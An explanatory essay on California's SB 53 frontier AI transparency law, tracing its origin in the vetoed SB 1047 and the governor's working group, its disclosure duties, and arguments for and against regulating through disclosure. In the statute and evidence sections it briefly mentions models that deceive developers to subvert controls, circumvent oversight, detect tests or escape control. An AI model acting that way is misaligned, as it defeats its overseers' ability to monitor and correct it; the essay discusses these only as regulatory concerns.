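# Disclosure as evidence generation: the case for regulating frontier AI through transparency, and its critics

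## What SB 53 makes developers disclose, and the report behind it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires large developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe, follow what they publish, and report certain incidents to the state. It sets no minimum level of safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a law firm's briefing. It was the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

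The argument for regulating AI through disclosure starts from how little governments know. A group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice concluded in 2025 that evidence on the most serious risks was still limited, and that mandatory disclosure would help produce more. They called such measures evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that mainly produce information on which later rules can be based. Critics reply that companies free to choose what they disclose, and how, will publish vague or flattering documents. Some of these critics want binding limits on models immediately, while other opponents want no mandate at all. The strength of the argument depends a good deal on what the law requires.

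### From the veto to the signature

SB 53 took the place of a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener also wrote and carried through the legislature in 2024. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, install a means of shutting it down, assess its risks and submit to third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance.

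Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected partly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it lacked a scientific basis. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a disaster before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, but wrote that any such approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

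That same month he asked three people to supply some: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments. It received more than 60 submissions, most of them from universities, industry and civil society. Several commenters warned that outside evaluation of AI models was an immature field with no agreed standards. Newsom released the final version on 17 June 2025. The Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), contrasted it with a proposal then before Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

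The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles and takes no position on any bill. Its motto is "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on their knowledge and make sure that outsiders can check their claims.

Wiener's new bill had been before the legislature since January 2025. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended it to follow the working group more closely. The committee's analysis of 16 July, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and to state how much access outside testers got before a release and what limits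 they put on those testers.

Little of this survived the amendments of 5 September, which removed the audits, whistleblower protection for contractors and the publication of internal-use assessments, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In a second analysis, dated 11 September and also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's staff explained the cuts as a response to the bill's opponents. Most of these were business associations, while Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would bind, supported it. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The Office of the Governor of California called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence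 industry* (2025). Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were more guarded in the same release, saying the act "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined.

SB 53 largely left Newsom's complaint about scope unaddressed. Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left that problem to later legislation. The two bills therefore differ mainly in what they require of the few companies that develop the largest models.

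### The duties in the statute

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the act's duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

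The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The act does not cover bias in hiring software or fraud by a person who uses a chatbot.

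Four kinds of document follow from this.

Each large frontier developer must publish on its website a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used inside the company might circumvent oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must also comply with its framework, and this requirement is the closest thing in the act to a rule of conduct.

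Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers may put all this in the system card or model card that many companies already publish with a new model.

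**Summaries of internal-use assessments.** Companies often run their most capable models in-house for months before release, if they release them at all. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer communicates to the state. The public does not see them, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

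**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the July version of the bill counted any unauthorised access. One category, which doesn't require actual harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Members of the public may also file reports. These reports are also confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual summary for the legislature and the governor.

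Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

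The act also protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Other employees keep the general protection that California labour law already gave them.

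A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law without incurring this penalty.

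### Disclosure, standards and verification

Arguments about SB 53 center on three regulatory tools that are easy to confuse. Disclosure means a company must say what it does. A standard is a test, threshold or format that someone outside the company sets and the company must meet. Verification is an independent check that what the company disclosed is true and complete.

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon can test it on hard virology questions and compare its score with those of human specialists. Bommasani and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists.

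Under a disclosure rule, the developer chooses the test and the score that would cause concern, then publishes both along with the result. Readers who find that threshold too lenient can object but can't change it. Under a standard, a public body sets the test, the threshold, or the safeguards that a model above the threshold must have before release, so the company can no longer pass by choosing an easier test. Under verification, an outside assessor gets access to the model, reruns the test, and reports whether the published result holds up. A thorough assessor would also look for tests that went badly and that the developer left out of the report.

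Each tool can exist without the others. The audits in the July bill would have checked only whether a company followed its own protocol, however weak, and not whether it met an outside standard. The enacted law mostly requires disclosure. It also makes each company's framework enforceable as a standard of sorts, but the company writes the framework and may rewrite it. The ban on false statements lets the Attorney General sue over a dishonest report, but the act itself doesn't assign any official to inspect models or rerun tests.

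The working group wanted more than SB 53 requires. Bommasani and colleagues described disclosure requirements "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers" and called third-party risk assessment essential. They also favoured a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid safety testing, which exposes outside testers to bans or even lawsuits. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's sponsors claimed that it implements four of the group's recommendations: openness about safety practices, openness about testing before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. That list includes neither the safe harbour nor independent evaluation. The legislature's findings declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the committee's staff noted in the September analysis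 that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

| Subject | Working group report, June 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Publish information on data acquisition, safety practices, security, testing before release, and downstream impact | In part: safety practices, security and summaries of testing. Nothing on data acquisition or downstream impact; internal-use assessments go to the state in confidence |
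| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering dangers that break no existing law; weigh covering contractors | Yes, for dangers from catastrophic risk as well as violations of the act, but only for employees in risk-related jobs; no contractors |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, with narrow criteria at first | Yes, closely matching the advice |
| Independent evaluation | Essential, as a check on developers' own claims | No duty to use evaluators; developers must describe their approach to using them and disclose how far they took part |
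| Legal protection for outside researchers | A safe harbour for independent safety testing | None |
| Standards written by policymakers | Clear standards to shape what companies publish | None beyond a list of required topics; developers describe how they incorporate existing national, international and industry standards |

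## The case for disclosure: it produces the evidence later rules need

The case for disclosure begins with the fact that the company developing a frontier model knows far more about its risks than the public or the state does. The company works with the model for months before anyone else can, chooses the tests and sees every result, while legislators see what it decides to release. Bommasani and colleagues start from this gap and argue, roughly, that the state has to decide whether to regulate before good evidence on the gravest risks exists, and that it can go wrong by acting or by waiting. On their account, a duty to publish gives some of what developers know to people who can use it to write better rules, or to conclude that the existing ones are enough.

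The case for disclosure is strongest as an argument about what to do first. A legislator who thinks AI catastrophes are science fiction and one who expects them within a few years will disagree about almost any limit on frontier models, but both have reason to want the developers' test results. If the risks turn out to be small, the burden will have been some paperwork for a few rich companies.

### What developers know

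Between Newsom's veto in September 2024 and the working group's final report in June 2025, evidence grew that frontier models might help someone make a weapon. Most of the evidence Bommasani and colleagues cite came from the developers. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk as medium for weapons, cybersecurity and models acting without human oversight. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In February Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy such weapons. In May it added safeguards to that model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out the need for them. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting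 major cyberattacks.

The companies published these warnings voluntarily. If they had kept quiet, the working group would have had much less to cite, and Newsom would have had less reason to sign a bill.

A developer can have the best information about its model and still not have good information. Bommasani and colleagues describe the methods for testing models as immature, with no common standards for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. They also cite evidence that models can often detect a test, in which case the results might understate the harm a model could do in real use. A duty to publish can reveal only what the developer has found, which is one reason the group called assessment by outsiders essential. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and they have more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff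 and no commercial tie to the result.

### The evidence dilemma

The group took its account of the state's position from an international report on AI safety that 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an evidence dilemma, in which acting early on weak evidence might lead to useless or unnecessary measures, while waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to limit the damage if capabilities jump suddenly. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the same passage to legislators in their September analysis of SB 53.

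Many harms that people associate with AI don't pose this dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues list scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms with established evidence. The evidence is only partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over a model. Experts interpret it so differently that some think society-wide harm is decades away and others think it could come within months. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk consists almost entirely of harms with only partial evidence.

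The group used the early internet as an example of the harm waiting can do. Its designers had built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with such incidents one at a time, and by the time the network became commercial, the insecure design was too entrenched to replace.

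SB 1047 had raised the opposite worry, that the state would act too soon. The group's response to both worries is evidence-generating policy, which lets the state act early without much regret if the danger fades.

The case for disclosure depends on what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. They accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and comparison with past cases. They also ask policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as a search engine. This implies, though they don't say so explicitly, that a developer tells the state little about marginal risk if it publishes its model's score on a virology test without showing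 how novices do with a search engine.

The working group's three leaders and 17 other researchers developed the argument in a journal article on 31 July 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. They proposed that governments encourage developers and outsiders to test models before release, and that both disclose whether the developer paid the testers, how long the testers had, what access they got, and whether they were free to report unfavourable results. Without those facts, a reader can't tell whether a good result came from a thorough test or a rushed one, and the article cited press reports that companies under pressure to release models were spending less time on tests. It also recommended tracking harms after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

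The same article argued that publishing information does not by itself make it evidence a legislature can rely on. Medicine has formal systems for grading the strength of studies and combining those that disagree, but AI policy has hardly begun to build either. If each company reports results from its own tests, legislators might have more to read without getting a better idea of the risk. To address this, the article supported bodies like Bengio's panel, which could judge and combine the results.

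### Who can use the information

Bommasani and colleagues identify three ways in which a government can use what developers disclose.

A government agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits may be buying a service that one company has built on another company's frontier model. The agency needs information about that model to check what it is getting.

Disclosure also gives lawmakers evidence for writing rules, which is why this approach is called evidence-generating policy. Governments can leave published safety practices alone if they look adequate, and legislate where they show a gap.

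Finally, governments usually have few staff to enforce their rules, and knowing how each developer behaves lets them concentrate on those that behave worst. SB 53 supports this fairly directly, since the Attorney General can compare a large developer's published framework with whatever comes to light about its conduct.

Confidential reports to an agency could serve all three purposes. The group still preferred publication in many cases because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society organisations often notice harm before officials do, and governments have limited resources to look for it. Companies that build products on a frontier model can also adjust their own precautions once they know its weaknesses. The group also expected verified disclosures to lead companies to compete on safety, because their reputations would be at stake.

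Requiring publication means accepting less detail. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency. The release conceded that SB 53's disclosures were "more high level" but stressed that companies would have to post them publicly. Readers outside government would therefore get information under SB 53 that the European rules do not give them, though probably less than European officials get.

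Critics usually object that forced publication exposes security weaknesses and trade secrets, compels speech and slows companies down. Bommasani and colleagues don't deny that it can cause these problems, but they think AI companies' disclosure practices are so immature that most could publish a good deal more before any of the problems became serious. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They can describe a risk in general terms without explaining how to exploit it, and they lose little by publishing what competitors already know.

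The compelled-speech objection is harder to answer. According to the group, American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure mandate when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is modest. A model's release date meets that test, but a company's judgement of how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe may not. That judgement is the information legislators most want.

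Some evidence can only come after release, because developers test for the dangers they have thought of. Incident reports can reveal dangers they missed, without regulators having to list every harm in advance. The group admitted that such systems have a mixed record. Compliance has been low even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to drugs and vaccines, and the federal government expected its cyber-incident reporting programme to cost billions of dollars over ten years. The group advised starting with a narrow set of events, as SB 53 does, and widening it as reports came in.

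### Tobacco and oil

The historical part of the argument rests mainly on two industries that knew their products were dangerous and told the public otherwise.

Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. From that year on, they publicly stressed how uncertain the science was and supported research organisations that would call for more studies. One executive, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, explained the strategy: "Doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal requirement put a line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line over anything stronger, and they fought a South Dakota bill that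 would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release their internal documents. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, agreeing to pay between $200 billion and $240 billion over the first 25 years.

In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute, working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, reported that rising carbon dioxide was linked to rising temperatures and could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. The research institute considered a 25% increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company called such projections speculative. In 1980 the trade association published a booklet that played down the climate risk of burning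 more fossil fuel. Six months earlier John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University, had told its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Bommasani and colleagues infer that an industry with private knowledge of its product's risks can distort public understanding for decades if nobody makes it share what it knows. They also think secrecy hurt the companies in the end, since open and independently checked safety practices would have exposed them to fewer lawsuits. From the oil case, they conclude that independent risk assessment could have given officials the evidence to act earlier.

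The group took care not to accuse anyone, writing that AI companies' motives need not match those of tobacco and oil companies and noting that many AI companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Some commenters on the draft went further, objecting that AI companies are more cooperative than the companies in the comparison because they already publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and release some model weights. The group recorded the objection without conceding it, and wrote that only time would show whether the companies' public declarations led to real accountability.

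The objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens the case for a law. A company that discloses willingly today can stop when a bad result would delay a profitable release, and a duty to publish is meant to prevent that. The duty also places little burden on a willing company. If these companies really are cooperative, the law adds less disclosure, but it still binds any company that later changes its mind.

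The two cases don't show that disclosure would have produced new evidence about the hazard, because outside scientists had the essential findings in both. Published studies tied smoking to cancer before the companies' campaign of doubt had got far, and ExxonMobil's projections matched those of academics. The public didn't know that the companies' own researchers agreed. Disclosure would have made the doubt much harder to spread, which is a real benefit.

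Anyone could study smokers, but nobody outside a frontier AI company can study a model it has not released, and the terms of service for released models often forbid the most useful tests. In this respect, the case for disclosure is stronger for AI than for the industries used to illustrate it.

Tobacco companies were also subject to a disclosure rule, the warning on the packet, but they had helped to make it vague, and it failed to convey what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues read the episode as a reason to add verification. They wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Elsewhere they call transparency an instrumental goal, which matters for what it leads to, and say that it guarantees neither accountability nor redress for people whom AI harms. They acknowledge the fear of "transparency washing",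 in which openness replaces real improvement. They recommend publication under clear standards, together with a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it.

Their examples of successful regulation fit the same pattern. Pesticide approvals, building codes and seat belts, which they chose to show that an industry can thrive under regulation, all rely on binding requirements. The federal government mandated seat belts in 1968, after nine years of fact-finding and debate that followed Volvo's introduction of the modern belt. The group thought society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. So even by the group's own examples, evidence-gathering is justified by the binding rules it leads to, and those rules need to come fairly soon.

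### Why the bill's author and Anthropic wanted it

Wiener described SB 53 in similar terms when Newsom signed it. In a statement released by the governor's office, he said the state had a responsibility to support innovation while setting guardrails "to understand and reduce risk". Several of the bill's supporters based their whole case on understanding. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, said in a press release from Wiener's office that the bill would help supply "the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI". Jessica Newman, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had reviewed the working group's draft, expected the published information to reveal signs of threats in time.

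Several developers had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and publish safety protocols. Wiener's office also argued that writing those commitments into law would be fairer to companies because it would hold them all to the same duty.

Anthropic gave this argument more weight than any other. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, five days before the Senate's final vote, and warned that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that by December, when the company published the framework it would follow under the act, it was arguing that the law kept companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. This matters for the evidence argument because the working group had based its picture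 of rising risk largely on documents that companies were free to stop publishing.

Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the main alternative, and praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. KQED quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on SB 1047, saying the field was moving so fast that precise tests written into law would be too rigid and would soon go out of date. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) again praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

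Anthropic had an interest in this outcome. By its own account, the bill would formalise what it was already doing, so the law would require little change from it and bind competitors who did less. A rule that suits a company may still be a good one, and rigid tests do date quickly in a field where one year's hardest benchmark can be routine the next. But Amodei's objection is stronger against tests fixed in a statute than against tests an agency can revise. Anthropic itself asked for regulators with the power to update the rules, and for developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than SB 53 requires.

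### What a disclosure is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it would improve a person's choice. The following example applies this measure to a safety report, using invented numbers.

A state is deciding whether to impose a rule on a developer. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer's safeguards are bad. If they are bad and there is no rule, society loses 40. If they are good and there is a rule, society loses 10 to the needless burden. In the other two cases there is no loss, because the rule repairs bad safeguards and good safeguards need no rule.

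Without further information, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 if the state leaves the developer alone and 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it imposes the rule, so it should impose the rule.

Now suppose the developer must publish a report that reveals a share *f* of bad cases and never raises a false alarm. When the report reveals bad safeguards, the state imposes the rule and loses nothing. When the report is clean, the state has two options. It can impose the rule regardless, which still costs 7 on average over all cases. Or it can trust the report and drop the rule, in which case it misses the bad safeguards that went unrevealed and loses 0.3 × (1 − *f*) × 40, or 12(1 − *f*). It will take whichever is smaller, so the report is worth

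7 − min[7, 12(1 − *f*)].

| Share of bad cases revealed (*f*) | Best response to a clean report | Expected loss | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rule | 0 | 7 |
| 0.8 | No rule | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | No rule | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | Rule anyway | 7 | 0 |

A disclosure has value only if it can change a decision. With these losses, the state should drop the rule only if the chance of bad safeguards falls below 20%. At *f* = 0.6, a clean report lowers that chance from 30% to about 15%, so the state should drop the rule. At *f* = 0.4, a clean report lowers it to just over 20%, so the state imposes the rule whatever the report contains. The report therefore has no value when *f* is below about 0.42, even though it still exposes some developers with bad safeguards.

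In this example the report's whole benefit is that it spares good developers a rule they don't need, because the state starts out worried enough to regulate on suspicion. Suppose instead that the state put the chance of bad safeguards at 10%. Its expected loss would then be 4 if it left the developer alone and 9 if it imposed a rule, so it would not regulate without new evidence. A report that revealed a share *f* of bad cases would be worth 4*f*, and even a weak report would help, because any bad result would lead the state to act. California after the veto of SB 1047 behaved more like this second state, and the case for disclosure is easier to make for such a state. In either version, the report is worth nothing if the state could not act on a bad result.

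The July 2025 journal article pointed to if-then protocols as one way to ensure that evidence leads to action. Fields such as budget policy and disaster response use them to settle in advance what a government will do when particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

SB 53 gives no agency the job of studying the published frameworks and transparency reports and recommending rules on safeguards. Its main provision for learning from experience requires California's Department of Technology to review new evidence each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the September amendments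 removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the frameworks or reports revealed a dangerous gap in safeguards, and the developer had broken no existing promise, the legislature would have to pass another bill to require a fix.

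## The critique: without standards, disclosure yields boilerplate and self-serving assessments

Under SB 53, the people who know a frontier model best also write the main public account of its risks. These accounts help the state only if they expose a large enough share of developers with bad safeguards. Critics expect that share to be small even if no company lies, because each company decides how to measure its risks and how precisely to describe them.

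Few of these critics oppose transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the act "a good first step" in its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, and objected mainly to copying it into federal law. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, praised the working group's draft report and asked for more detail. Two January 2026 essays from Stanford Law School, *California’s Disclosure Gambit* and *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, rate the act poorly but accept disclosure as a start. Much of the criticism applies more to the act than to Bommasani and colleagues, who had asked for standards and independent checks.

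Critics describe four problems. Vague wording is the safest choice for a company's lawyers. Companies use different tests, so readers can't compare their results. Each company picks the tests and thresholds by which it judges itself. And nobody has the job of checking what companies publish.

### Why lawyers prefer vague text

SB 53 penalises a large developer for departing from its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named virology test until it has installed two named safeguards. If it releases such a model early, the Attorney General has an easy case. If the company promises only "safeguards appropriate to the risk", the Attorney General has to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the company will find experts to say otherwise. The penalty therefore discourages precise promises, and a careful lawyer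 will advise the second wording.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that, in the extreme case, nothing in the act stops a company from stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can also drop a promise it regrets by publishing a new version of its framework with a justification, which does not have to convince anyone.

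American companies have faced a similar choice for two decades. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required them to list in their annual reports the main factors that make their shares risky. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about, so companies have a reason to warn of everything in general terms. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, 2017) tracks annual reports from 1996 to 2013, using software that sorts text into topics. The reports grew longer and more repetitive, with more boilerplate and fewer specifics. New regulatory requirements explained most of the extra length, and just three of the 150 topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of it.

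Although that seems to support the critics' prediction, other researchers found the same risk sections informative. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues reported that companies facing greater risk listed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. Investors seemed to use the information, since the sections' content was reflected in share volatility and market value.

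Both findings can be true, because stock phrases can pile up in a document while the rest still varies with the facts, and researchers who process thousands of filings can find a pattern that a person reading one filing would miss. Campbell and colleagues also had share prices to compare the text with. SB 53 covers only a handful of developers, and no market price tracks the chance that a model will help somebody make a weapon. The evidence that disclosures are informative therefore transfers less well to frontier AI than the evidence that they fill up with boilerplate.

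Vague text still has some use. After an accident, journalists, employees and the Attorney General can ask a company that promised "appropriate" safeguards what it had considered appropriate, and why. CDT predicted that developers would be more reluctant to skip a critical pre-release test if they had to admit it publicly. This pressure works best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company ran a test, and does much less to show how dangerous the model is.

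### Results that readers can't compare

CDT's comments on the draft report, which concerned the voluntary disclosures of early 2025, pointed out that companies use different technical methods to assess the same capability. One developer might give its model multiple-choice questions about viruses, while another might measure how much its model helps novices with a laboratory task. If the first reports a score of 70% and the second reports that novices did a third better with the model's help, both reports may be true, but a legislator can't tell from them which model is more dangerous.

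CDT considered a rating such as "low" or "medium" of limited value on its own, because it lacks the detail that researchers need and the nuance that officials need. It also thought outsiders could not assume that a developer's assessment was rigorous, even if it was made in good faith. As an example, CDT cited the research organisation Epoch AI, which tested OpenAI's o3-mini model on a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath and got results substantially different from OpenAI's own. CDT therefore asked for enough scientific detail to let independent experts criticise and replicate each assessment, whereas SB 53 requires summaries.

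CDT also worried about the timing of reports. Developers now often change their models in steps that may each be too small to justify a new report but can together change a model's capabilities considerably. CDT suggested that the state require updated reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases. SB 53 leaves this gap open, since small model updates don't trigger a new transparency report.

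Disclosure formats will probably converge to some extent without a mandate. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read one another's reports and face the same questions from journalists and customers, so the tests that readers find useful may spread. But a company whose model does badly on a popular test has a reason to keep using a different one.

### Choosing your own test

The Stanford essay on the "disclosure gambit" objects that companies choose their own tests and must describe what they do, but don't have to prove that it prevents harm. The act does not even forbid releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests.

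A company can benefit from this freedom without cheating. Suppose each of several reasonable tests would expose bad safeguards 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. If a developer with bad safeguards commits to one test in advance, there is an 80% chance that its published result will expose them. If it runs two tests and publishes the more favourable result, the chance falls to 64%, because both tests must expose the problem.

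The effect on a report's value can be calculated from the invented numbers used earlier, where 30% of developers had bad safeguards, leaving those developers alone caused society a loss of 40, and a needless rule caused a loss of 10.

| Tests the developer can choose from | Bad cases the report exposes | Value of the report to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.1 |
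| 4 | 41% | 0 |

When a developer can choose among four tests, the state does best to ignore a clean report and impose the rule anyway. Assuming that the tests are independent exaggerates this effect, because real tests of the same model tend to miss the same problems. Still, every result in the table comes from an accurate report of a real test, so a ban on false statements would not help. Requiring developers to name the test in advance would help, and so would requiring them to publish every result.

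The scores in the Stanford essays are weaker evidence than this argument. The first essay gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles. The second rates it on ten, using a different scale, and gives it nothing higher than "partial". Both take their principles from a general framework for responsible AI, so the act loses points on matters it wasn't meant to cover, such as the quality of training data or the explainability of a model's output. The first essay also notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These cases show that disclosure alone doesn't eliminate a problem, but not that it had no effect, since nobody knows how much worse matters would have been without it.

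### Nobody checks

SB 53 provides for no routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and so to catch only fairly egregious cases. The group pointed to bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require outside audits.

This problem makes the other three worse because readers without access to a company's internal results have only the published document. Regulators with that access would notice if the company had published only the best of four tests. They could also ask what "appropriate" meant and rerun two companies' models on the same questions.

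The group also objected that the act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a system already on the market. This goes slightly too far, because the company must follow its own framework, and the framework may promise action. But the company has to do only what the framework promises. The group warned that a federal copy of the act would become outdated. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend a definition fairly easily, whereas Congress may take years to do so even when everyone agrees. The group wanted any federal law to let an agency update the requirements and respond to emergencies.

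### Why economic theory predicts the opposite

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in which sellers reveal nearly everything even when no law requires it. This result, known as unravelling, directly challenges the critics' argument.

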